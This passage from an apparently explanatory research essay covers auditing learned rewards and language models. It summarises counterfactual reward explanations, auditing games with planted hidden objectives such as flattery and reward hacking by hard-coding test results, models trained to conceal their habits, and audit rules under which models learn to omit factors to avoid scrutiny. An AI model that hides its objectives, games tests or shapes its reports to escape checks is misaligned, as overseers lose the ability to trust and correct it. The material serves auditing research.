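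This experiment would not test whether the bars are accurate, because people might find the fault even with inaccurate ones. Participants in the driving studies could likewise rank priorities from HRA's bars.

Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, replaced the human reader with a neural network. Their explanations show a short piece of an agent's behaviour, an alternative that starts from the same state, and the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a viewer can guess that the reward penalises swerving. To choose the pairs, the researchers scored each one on six criteria:

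- validity: the two rewards differ a lot
- proximity: the two pieces of behaviour are otherwise similar
- diversity: the pair differs from those already shown
- state importance: the pair starts where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others
- realisticness: the alternative earns a high reward compared with the original, so an agent trained on the reward might plausibly behave that way
- sparsity: both pieces are short

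One study used adversarial IRL to learn a reward in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. It then searched for the pairs of behaviours with the highest weighted sum of six scores, using adjustable weights. A stand-in network received 800 pairs, described by 46 handmade features such as the average distance from an object. The network was then tested on predicting the average reward for unfamiliar behaviour and the difference in reward between the two behaviours in a pair.

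The network did much better than guessing, and better with carefully chosen pairs than with random ones. But its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so they accounted for no more than about 36% of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest several causes, including too few examples, information lost in the features, and a learned reward that often differed between apparently similar situations. Potential-based shaping may also have lowered the correlation, because it can change the average reward of a short piece of behaviour without affecting any choice. A change of scale or an added constant would not affect the correlation.

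Large differences in reward helped the network most, while short examples helped little or not at all. People might need short examples more, since they can't compare dozens of features at once. The experiment used a single learned reward and no human readers. Its random pairs were also genuine explanations with the correct rewards attached, whereas a scrambled control would have attached the rewards to the wrong behaviour.

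### Looking for a planted objective

Language-model researchers now run a similar test called an auditing game. They train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden reward-hacking objective. But once a team knows the answer, it can't repeat the game with a different tool.

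In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some versions learned the habit from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. Further training made the models less likely to admit the habit when asked. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses about the habit was right.

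| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the 13 tool configurations was a decomposed reward, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence on whether one would help. The closest was an SAE that listed active features inside the model being audited, rather than inside a separate reward network like IR3's. The SAE gave little benefit on average, but it helped considerably in one case, a document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this scepticism in 8 of 16 attempts with the SAE and in 1 of 16 without it. Several other tools did better,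 with 14 or 15 successful attempts.

These failures are relevant to any chart of reward components. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the SAE picked out features for competitive programming and its input formats. The investigator then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. With another model, the Petri summaries described enthusiasm that grew during a conversation, and the investigator mistook it for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like these, where a tool can surface the right evidence without improving the final answer. The fair test of an IR3 scorecard would therefore be to compare how many planted habits investigators find with and without it. The benchmark would suit IR3 in one respect, because the original Llama is available for comparison with each altered version.

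Results also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the habit. Across tools, success averaged 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, where 9 of 12 additional tools did worse than ordinary chat. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise finds that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on the training method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a valid test model should reliably show the planted behaviour and remain about as capable as the model it came from. Even in such a model, a planted habit may be easier to find than one that emerged during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted habits also help with natural ones.

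### Audit rules and the incentive to leave things out

All these tests take time, so an auditor will usually check only some components, and the obvious choice is those with the largest bars. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* how this can backfire when the explainer is scored on the checks. They studied language models that rate, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question affected their answer. A checker replaces one part several times, measures the share of replacements that change the answer, and penalizes the model by the squared difference between that share and its rating.

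Suppose a question has two parts, each of which changes the answer half the time. The checker can test only one part, using three replacements, and it picks each part with probability proportional to its rating. Three replacements can never change the answer exactly half the time, so an accurate rating of 0.5 incurs an average penalty of 0.25/3, or about 0.083. If the model rates both parts 0, the checker tests nothing and there is no penalty. A model trained to minimise penalties would therefore learn to leave out both parts. Adding a bonus for each part reported and checked would instead reward the model for overrating parts that had no effect.

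The remedy is to reserve a fraction α of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. In this example, rating both parts 0 then incurs an average penalty of α × (0.25 + 0.083), so honest ratings have a lower penalty only if α is above 25%. If the parts changed the answer 90% of the time, an α of about 4% would be enough. In simulations with an agent that always chose the highest-scoring report, reserving 10% of the checks raised the share of truthful reports from 63% to about 98%.

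The paper's main illustration, a question about hiring, is less convincing. Each part of that question changes the answer either always or never, so honest ratings would match every check and, like silence, incur no penalty. The evidence from real language models is also limited. When Zhang and colleagues showed five commercial models a table of expected payoffs, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest payoff. Given only a description of the audit rule, the models adapted much less.

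A fixed formula produces the same risk bar whether or not anyone checks it. But people or language models often choose and name the components, and they may have a reason to avoid scrutiny. If a developer divides the −1.0 for risk into five hazards worth −0.2 each, an auditor who checks only the two largest bars will test progress and fuel and never look at risk. The same problem arises if a company trains a reward network, or the language model that names its features, to pass the auditor's checks. An auditor can reduce the problem by checking some bars at random, including small ones, and by testing a few concerns that are not on the chart.
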